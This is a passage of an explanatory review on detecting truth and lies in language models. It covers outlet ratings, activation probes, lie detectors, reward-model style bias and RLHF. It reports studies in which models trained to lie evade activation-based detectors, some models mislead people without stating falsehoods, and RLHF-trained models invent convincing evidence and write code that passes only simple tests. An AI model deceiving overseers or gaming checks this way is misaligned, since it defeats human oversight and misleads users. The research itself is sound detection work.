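GPT-4o alone did worse than always answering "refuted", so wording and stored knowledge were not enough. It scored 19 points higher as part of InFact, which retrieves evidence. The best system beats always answering "refuted" by 14 points. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

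InFact and HerO also had an advantage over a fact-checker facing a new claim, because they searched documents that the organisers had already gathered for each claim. The organisers found some of these documents by using the annotators' own questions and answers as search queries. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, found that for some claims the collection included articles by human fact-checkers about the same claim, so a system could have copied the verdict. The organisers have since released a version without those articles.

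In that contest, a system got credit for a correct verdict only if its evidence was similar enough to the annotators'. The winner scored 63%, compared with 11% for the organisers' baseline. A system that judged claims by style and retrieved nothing would have scored zero. But the rule compared wording, so good evidence from a different page could fail. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), the next year's contest replaced this rule with a language model that breaks the annotators' evidence into single facts and measures how many the system found.

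Neither rule can show that the verdict follows from the evidence. A system could retrieve the right page and still answer "refuted" because the claim sounds like a rumour. Schuster and colleagues' method would expose this by changing the fact in the retrieved page, but not the claim, and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Reputation as a guide to evidence

Outlet reputation matters again when a system retrieves evidence, because pages contradict each other and the system has to choose which to rely on. The contest's collection holds an average of 955 documents per claim. The sites that appear most often are a US biomedical library, Wikipedia, Quora (where anyone can post an answer), the *New York Times* and CNN.

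A simple model shows what reputation should contribute. Suppose page *j* is right about the claim with probability *r*<sub>j</sub>, and pages make their mistakes independently. Let *s*<sub>j</sub> be 1 if the page supports the claim and −1 if it contradicts it, and let π be the share of similar claims that are true. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{pages})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pages})} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_j s_j \log\frac{r_j}{1-r_j}$$

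Each page gets a weight that depends on its reliability, and one way to estimate that reliability is from the outlet's record. Based on the share of accurate items that BuzzFeed News found, a mainstream page would get a weight of about 5.0 and a partisan page 0.85, so it would take six partisan pages to outweigh one mainstream page. With Park and colleagues' figures, the weights are 1.15 for outlets rated real and 0.75 for those rated fake, so two pages from outlets rated fake would outweigh one from an outlet rated real. These rates are for whole articles, and a misleading article can still be right about a particular fact, so the true weights are probably higher. But the comparison shows that ratings help much more in separating mainstream from partisan outlets than in choosing among partisan ones.

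This is a better use of outlet ratings than copying them onto articles. For the *Daily Mail* story about Roy Moore, a system would find a Reuters report with the same $95 million figure and classify it as correct, regardless of the *Mail*'s own rating.

The method is weakest when pages aren't independent. Most of the errors that BuzzFeed News found on mainstream pages repeated one unconfirmed report about how George H. W. Bush would vote. The formula would count every repetition as new evidence and rate the report as almost certainly true. It would also underrate a true story that only a low-rated outlet has reported, because no trusted page confirms it yet.

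Reputation can also become a shortcut again if a system learns that claims are usually false when unreliable sites dominate the search results. The system can then give a verdict without reading any of the pages, much as Hansen and colleagues' models may have done.

Sometimes a claim's source is enough to judge it. PolitiFact gave its worst rating to a claim that new Republican senators had pledged to abolish food stamps, because the story came from a self-described satirical website. More often, fact-checkers can consult a primary record instead of news coverage. When Donald Trump said that US economic output had never fallen in a quarter, PolitiFact used official figures, which showed negative growth 42 times in 68 years. A system that finds those figures still has to rely on the agency that published them, but it doesn't need a rating for any news outlet.

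## Truth detectors that read a language model's activations

Some researchers try to detect truth with a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. They mostly test probes on short statements of fact, not news. Each statement has its own label, which is nearly always correct, so these studies show whether a detector can learn something other than truth even when few labels are wrong.

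### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Meta's LLaMA 2 7B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token.

To build a probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and run each one through the model. They record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, because only there has the model processed the whole statement. If *h* is that list of numbers, logistic regression finds a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

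$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. To score a new statement, they record its activations at the same layer and calculate *p*. The language model itself doesn't change, and the probe receives only the activations, not the words.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use an even simpler method, which they call mass-mean probing. They average the model's activations on the true statements, subtract the average for the false ones, and use the difference as *w*.

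Researchers hope that such a probe detects what the model treats as true, however it is worded. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model needs this information to predict text. For example, the sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to call the idea an old misconception. If the probe works as hoped, it could flag falsehoods in the model's own answers.

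### A worked example with negated statements

A probe can match its labels by using any feature in the activations that correlates with them. True statements about cities tend to pair names that often occur together, such as Paris and France, so a language model also tends to give them a higher probability. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA 2 70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. Adding "not" to the statements changed the correlations to −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

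Suppose the activations contain just two numbers. One is *t*, which is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The other is 2*a*, where *a* is +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. The 2 makes association more prominent than truth. These are the scores from two mass-mean probes, using half the difference between the averages as *w*:

| Statement | *t* | *a* | Probe trained on the first two statements | Probe trained on all four |
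|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −3 | +1 |

The first probe gets both of its training statements right and both negated ones wrong, although every label is correct. Truth (*t*) and association (*a*) always agree in the two training statements, so the probe can fit the labels with either one. Adding the negated statements to the training data makes it possible to distinguish them.

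If the activations contain truth with strength *m* and association with strength *n*, the first probe's score on a negated statement is (*m*² − *n*²)*t*. The score is right only if truth is stronger than association, which can vary by layer. In LLaMA 2 13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false for plain and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. The formula predicts this sequence as *m* rises from below *n* to above it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain facts were almost perfect on other plain facts but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they did well on both.

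### The first probes and their failure on negations

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false statements by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, which is equivalent to testing on held-out outlets.

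At the best of five layers, the classifier was 71% accurate with Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% accurate with LLaMA 2 7B. The same kind of classifier was only 54% accurate when it used BERT's representations of the sentences, so wording alone seems to explain little of the result.

As a further check, the researchers shuffled the labels. The classifier then fitted 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. They take this as a sign that the classifier relies on real patterns. But shuffling breaks the labels' links to both association and truth, so this check can't show which of the two the classifier used.

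In another test, on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had generated and three people had fact-checked, the detector's accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% with a better cut-off. GPT-4, asked directly whether the same statements were true, got 84% right.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for a larger LLaMA model and tested it on negated statements. It was 81% to 83% accurate on plain scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% accurate on negated ones, which is worse than guessing. They then added the plain facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

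Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in its training data. That seems right for the first result. The second result is less damaging, because the added negations made up only about 3% of the training statements. In the worked example, a mass-mean probe classifies negated statements correctly only if they make up more than 37.5% of its training data, though a neural network can make better use of rare exceptions. Levinstein and Herrmann also used only late layers.

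Their more general objection, which is harder to answer, is that a probe might detect whether a statement is both true and written in the style of Wikipedia, or both true and commonly believed, rather than truth alone. Better training data can rule out some of these alternatives, but researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know, and people tend to agree about those.

### Probes trained without labels

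Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, does without truth labels in training. It uses pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the probe gives them probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋, training minimises

$$L = \big[p_+ - (1 - p_-)\big]^2 + \min(p_+,\, p_-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term keeps the probe from assigning a probability of one half to every statement. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both conditions.

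*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimise the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let *g* be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. If the probe assigns probability *p*₊ = *g* to the "yes" version of each question and *p*₋ = 1 − *g* to the "no" version, both terms of the loss are 0. The feature the probe finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

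Their experiments with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, show this happening. CCS and two other unsupervised methods could usually tell whether a film review was positive. When the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

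In a subtler version, Alice answered a few example questions about the topics of texts. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while the other two methods mostly gave the right one.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe in the film experiment may only detect whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match, so it may not have found the beliefs of a simulated character. They also found that logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all their experiments. This suggests that correct labels help a great deal, even if they can't rule out every other feature a probe could learn instead of truth.

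### The best case for a truth direction

The results of Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests are hard to explain by topic or vocabulary. They trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and on "smaller than" versions. With the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, these probes were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words for every training method tested.

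To test whether likelihood explained the results, they trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes also did well on the Spanish translations, where true statements are usually likely, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are unlikely. The activations therefore contain information about truth beyond how likely the text is.

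Marks and Tegmark then changed the activations directly. They asked the model to label translations "TRUE" or "FALSE" and calculated *D*, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Next, they added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured the effect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, changed}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

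An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a mass-mean direction from plain and negated statements about cities to false statements had an effect of 0.85. Subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97 toward "FALSE". The model's answers about Spanish evidently depend on something that it also uses for cities. The logistic-regression direction from the same statements had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, respectively, so a probe can classify well without finding the direction that most affects the model's output.

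The likelihood direction also had an effect of 0.70 on the false translations, which weakens the result. Truth and likelihood almost coincide in that dataset, so repeating the experiment on negated translations would separate them better. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, with simple and uncontroversial statements, they can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, also found that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. They train on both kinds and look for a "truth subspace" of a few directions instead of one. The worked example has such a subspace, with one direction for truth and another that reverses when a statement contains "not".

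### When the language model has learned a shortcut

Even a carefully trained probe can fail if the language model itself has learned a misleading pattern. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such a pattern and varied its strength. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, and linked surnames to particular values. With probability *ρ*, a person gets the value linked to their surname. Otherwise, the value is a random choice from all *k* possibilities. The share of people who match their surname is therefore

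$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

If *ρ* is 0, a surname gives no information about birthplace. If *ρ* is 0.9 and there are 100 possible birthplaces, just over 90% of people with a given surname were born in the same place.

The team trained small language models on texts about 10,000 of these people. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 of those people and of new people whose names differed only in the middle name. A detector had to tell answers about people in the training data from answers the model had made up.

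Some detectors worked well when *ρ* was 0, but their AUC dropped as *ρ* rose, whether they used the model's confidence or a linear probe on its activations. When *ρ* was 0.9, most no longer had reasonable precision. The same pattern appeared after further training of an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. It also appeared when a profession was linked to the form of the question, which is a feature of style.

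A strong surname pattern lets the model confidently give a birthplace for someone it has never encountered. If it also uses the surname for people it has encountered, the activations in the two cases may be too similar for any probe to separate. Testing a probe on invented people is a little different from testing whether it detects falsehoods, because an invented person has no true birthplace.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models, including GPT-OSS-20B, using ordinary factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often names and terms from the question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those from the model's answer. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. For example, when asked which society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The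 correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which overlaps with "computer scientist" about an eighth as much. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiment because the groups may differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

### Transfer to new questions and new wording

Recent studies disagree about how well probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes generally fail on new tasks and that the directions they learn for different tasks tend to be at right angles. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts did better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than most probes trained on MMLU itself. Simple, clear training examples may sometimes matter more than training examples that closely match the test questions.

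Probes work less well on unusual wording even when they are trained on it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so any drop in performance reflects the model's activations and not a mismatch between training and test data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but it fell as the text became less predictable. Performance also fell on questions that the model could answer correctly. This counts against the hope that a probe can detect truth whatever the wording.

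### Probes that look for lies

Many probes are meant to catch a language model stating something false that it would normally contradict. They are often trained on examples in which a prompt tells the model to be honest or to lie. *Did you lie* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested detectors on such prompts and on 13 models that the team had trained to lie. More capable models were easier to catch when the prompt caused the lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. Many lie probes also fail a test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that separates what is true from what the user expects to hear.

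von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined which features the probes rely on. They had three language models answer yes-or-no questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A good probe should score the assistant's correct answers above the character's false ones.

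In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A detector could then predict the label from words such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", much as it can from a familiar outlet in a random split. In the second test, both answers followed the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer distinguished them. Two further tests set truth against another feature. One made wrong answers more likely by showing the model examples that rewarded them. The other asked for a sum in square brackets, then paired the right answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets.

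These are the AUCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training examples | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
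| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Plain and negated facts, plus correct answers that disobey the prompt | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes in the second and third rows were trained on examples whose prompts revealed the label, and they scored below chance when both answers had the same prompt. The probes in the first and fourth rows were trained without that clue, and their scores hardly dropped. But all four probes almost always ranked a wrong answer that followed instructions above a right answer that didn't. Assistants normally follow instructions and tell the truth, so training examples seldom show one without the other.

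The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Some of its training examples tell the model to give only wrong answers, so the correct answer is unlikely and goes against the instruction. Because the training targeted the features in the last two tests, the probe's perfect scores there are unsurprising. Its 0.976 with the characters is more impressive, since no such characters appeared in training. Other misleading features probably remain to be found. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on every test that set truth against another feature, but it scored 0.171 when both answers had the character's prompt.

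Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A news article can do the same by leaving out context.

### Wrong labels and confounded examples

Probes often perform worse on new topics, as news classifiers often do on unseen outlets. A news classifier's poor result may partly reflect the outlet labels, since even a perfect truth detector can score badly against them. But a perfect detector would score close to 100% on Levinstein and Herrmann's negated facts, so their classifier's score of 37% is a clear failure to recognise truth.

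Probes and detectors trained on outlet labels can also learn something other than truth for different reasons. An outlet's label is often wrong for an individual article, so a model that recognised truth would fit the labels worse than one that recognised outlets. Probes are usually trained on correctly labelled examples in which truth always occurs together with another feature, such as likelihood or obedience. A probe that detects the other feature therefore fits the data perfectly, just as one that detects truth does.

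When two features are confounded in a set of examples, researchers can separate them by adding cases where the features disagree, such as negated statements or disobedient answers. Adding more varied outlets can help a news classifier in a similar way, but it can't correct the labels.

The distinction is less clear when people are wrong about the facts. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If enough labels follow popular belief, a probe that detects popular belief will fit the labels better than one that detects truth, which is the same problem as with outlet labels.

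## Source and style signals in the training of language models

A probe can find only what a language model has already learned in training. The training text has no labels for truth, but its sources differ in both accuracy and style. A model may therefore learn what reliable writing sounds like long before anyone trains it to be truthful. People can later reinforce this link between style and reliability by rewarding answers that sound right and by writing tests in which the right answers share a style.

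### Learning what kind of author is writing

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, mostly from the web. A model that repeated the most common claim on a subject would repeat popular myths. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests why models often do better. Its "persona hypothesis" is that accurate sources have things in common, such as a formal style and agreement about certain facts, so a model can group them as one kind of author. The model then infers from the start of a text what kind of author is writing, and continues the text as that kind of author would.

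Outlet labels rest on the same idea, that the type of source is evidence about its next statement. But in language model training no rater groups the sources, and the model can group them by what they assert as well as by how they write.

*TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans, introduced a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat a misconception. In the original test, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and people on 94%. Joshi and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions, recorded as it read each question. The probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful with an F1 of about 0.65. Because Alpaca had not yet written the answer, Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it.

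They then fine-tuned Alpaca, which means training it further on a small set of examples. One version learned truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, another learned untruthful ones, and two controls learned ordinary trivia or search questions. The researchers judged the answers to the remaining questions, and to 83 questions about misconceptions from a different benchmark, BIG-bench:

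| Fine-tuning | Truthful on TruthfulQA | Truthful on BIG-bench misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 7% | 31% |
| Trivia questions | 15% | 45% |
| Search questions | 21% | 49% |

Training on truthful answers nearly doubled Alpaca's TruthfulQA score, although no fact in the training questions answered a test question. However, Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could pick up that habit without any concept of truth. On the BIG-bench questions, which guard against this, the score rose by only 5 points, or about four questions, and each score has a margin of error of about 11 points. Compared with the two controls, the gain is 10 to 14 points, which is still weak evidence from 83 questions. The effect of training on untruthful answers carried over much more clearly. Alpaca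 seems to have something like a general tendency to repeat myths that training can shift, but it was easier to increase than to reduce.

The hypothesis also requires that accurate sources resemble one another. To test this, the team trained tiny models on equations by invented authors. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the team picked one at random to count as true. In one version, two authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and a third did so at most 20% of the time. In the other, each author was right about only some operators.

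New authors then appeared with three of the four operators. In the first version, the model predicted that an accurate author would also get the fourth operator right and that an inaccurate author would get it wrong. In the second, it predicted that the most accurate new author would get the fourth operator wrong, because the most similar author in training had done so.

This is good evidence that a model can generalise from an author's record. But nothing in the equations marks one meaning as true, so the model learned that authors come in consistent groups. It could have learned the same thing from two groups with conflicting sets of myths. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features define the groups in real models, or whether those features are spurious.

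### Text that carries a mark of its source

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn how reliable a source has been and apply that to new claims. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about the people behind them. For example, the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz stands for Cleopatra, and a
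matching answer states that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, such as "qwerty". Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, while those with the other never did.

In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases but no questions about them. All of these definitions were correct, so only the tag could make a difference. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but clear over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models.

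This is the best controlled evidence that source signals can help. The model learned each source's record from statements it could check against other text, then used that record to judge statements it could not check. A good outlet rating should let a reader do the same.

A variation of the same experiment reproduced the main fault of outlet labels. Definitions with the reliable tag were true 95% of the time, and those with the unreliable tag 5% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training data contained answers that contradicted the false ones. A true report from a badly rated outlet, like the *Daily Mail* story about Roy Moore, would be at the same disadvantage.

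When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which doesn't fit a simple account of learned trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this result, and it reversed when they combined the two stages. They used only toy data, and they warn that a model could treat conspiracy theories that support one another as a reliable source.

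A web page's address already serves as a source tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of every document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

The address is an input because training scores the model only on how well it predicts the document. In the notation used earlier for news, a classifier trained on outlet labels estimates *P*(*R* | *X*), the rating given the text, while a model trained with addresses estimates *P*(*X* | *S*), the text given the outlet. The second model's training uses no label marking the *Mail* as unreliable, so no story can be mislabeled because of the outlet's rating.

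A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of text labelled with web addresses, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Ordinary pretraining averaged 55.7% and needed 240 billion tokens to match it. The model did just as well when the researchers replaced each address with a random string, and almost as well when they used a short description of the topic. Information about which documents belong together was therefore enough to produce the gain, without a site name that the model could recognise as reputable. However, a model could still work out from the documents which groups are useful.

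The gain is also weak evidence of improved truthfulness. The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training on more or better-selected text alone raised it to 37.8%, and the team ran each experiment only once.

The web address matters more when someone adds it to a question. On a set of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when given the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. The model's stored knowledge was the same each time, so the named source changed how it answered. This effect is useful for steering a model towards careful answers, but it is a risk when a model judges someone else's text, because a trusted name at the top might change the verdict on identical words. Researchers can test for this by changing only the outlet's name on an article.

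Pretraining with source information also has a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments on artificial grammars, models trained this way were worse at inferring hidden context from short prompts, though they caught up on longer ones. Under the persona hypothesis, a model infers the author from a few words, and a model that is usually given this information may be less likely to learn to infer it.

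### How a reward model learns preferences

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see pairs of answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then practises producing answers that get a high score. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the reward model gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

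$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the answers people chose. This loss depends only on the difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers, so any feature that distinguishes them can improve the fit.

Preference labels avoid the copying error of outlet labels, because someone has compared the two answers directly. But *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the labels show which answer people preferred, not why. If accurate answers also tend to be longer and tidier, a reward model can fit the choices by learning to score answers on length and layout.

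*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong and lowered its score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the one caused by the error.

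To measure this more widely, they took questions from chat, mathematics, programming and safety. They used language models, mainly GPT-4o, to produce correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The table gives the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The first and last columns compare answers in different styles.

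| Reward model | Correct answer is more detailed or formatted | Same style | Wrong answer is more detailed or formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A model that ignored style would score the same in all three columns. Skywork had the best average of nearly 40 models, but when style favoured the wrong answer, it did worse than random guessing overall and chose correctly only 28.4% of the time in mathematics. SOLAR instead favoured plain answers, so a reward model can also learn to prefer plainness for its own sake.

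People or automatic tests verified the answers to the chat, programming and mathematics questions, so these low scores reflect real failures to recognise correct answers, unlike low scores against outlet labels.

### Attempts to remove the style bias

The models in RM-Bench date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds biases in state-of-the-art reward models, including a preference for the phrasing of particular families of language models. The paper argues that subtracting one general style direction can't remove this signal, because it is mixed up with the content of the answers and changes with the question. Researchers now also test for subtler cues. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models on authority, assertiveness and sycophancy as well as length.

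Some features are easy to measure and correct for. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts features such as characters, exclamation marks and paragraph breaks, and adjusts the reward model at inference time.

Another remedy is to train on rewritten pairs that separate a feature from quality, much as SheepDog learned from restyled news. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), this brought reward models closer to people's preferences. The figures show how often each side preferred the answer with more of the feature:

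| Feature | Reward model before | Reward model after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 45% | 34% |
| Jargon | 48% | 23% | 21% |
| Vagueness | 61% | 39% | not given |

The improvements were large, and scores on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%. However, the target was agreement with people, who can also prefer a wrong answer.

A third approach replaces the single score with a rubric, a list of named qualities with a weight for each. *From Constitutions to Control* used preferences that a language model had produced while following a written set of principles. The principles discouraged sycophancy, yet the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Developers can see such a mistake in a rubric, and they can forbid a positive weight for any quality they consider bad. But a rubric doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked whether an answer satisfies it. If one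 item is "supports the answer with evidence", an answer may earn the points with invented evidence.

### When training on approval misleads people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how training a language model on such rewards affects people's judgement. They distinguish whether an answer is correct from two proxies: whether a person with limited time approves it, and the automatic score that stands in for that person's approval during training.

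In one task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The researchers used two reward models for this task, one built for it and one trained on general chat preferences. In the other task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after RLHF.

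| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward built for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the model's correctness, but its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and contained more believable invented evidence. Its faulty programs also passed the simple tests people wrote. A probe that had worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than guessing on this one. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often.

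A later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, weakens the result on stories. They examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories and the language model received only the first few hundred tokens of each. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

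Why this matters follows from a little algebra. If a share *p* of the answers is correct, and correct and wrong answers earn average rewards of *h* and *g*, the overall average is

$$ph + (1-p)g$$

Greater accuracy therefore increases the reward in proportion to *h* − *g*. A reward model without access to the story has little basis for telling a correct answer from an equally well-argued wrong one, so *h* and *g* are nearly equal and accuracy adds almost nothing to the reward. Only better arguments can increase it further. A news classifier without access to the court filing has the same problem, although its labels come from outlets rather than readers.

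When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. When they made those changes but kept the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. They could do only a few training runs, and they didn't repeat the study with human judges.

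Chandna and colleagues also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but they didn't rerun that experiment. Wen and colleagues' result therefore still shows well what happens when the judge lacks the evidence, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

### A truthfulness test that models can pass without the questions

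TruthfulQA labels individual answers as correct or incorrect, so there is no outlet to recognise. Its multiple-choice version still had a shortcut. Each question had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that many of the stored answers were paraphrases of one another because the benchmark was originally designed for free-form answers. A model can rule out options that mean the same thing, since only one option can be correct.

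Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on TruthfulQA with the questions hidden, where guessing would get at most 20%. In response, Evans and colleagues released a version with two options per question, the correct answer and the best wrong one, so that a model can no longer find the answer by picking the odd one out.

The two-option version has a different weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on six features of each answer, including its length, number of negations and amount of hedging. The classifier was given neither the questions nor any knowledge of the world, but it was right 68.9% of the time. Most of the signal came from negation. They report that 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

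This is partly due to the subject, since "no" is often the right way to begin answering a question that assumes a myth. The cue is therefore reasonable for these questions but misleading for a general measure of truthfulness.

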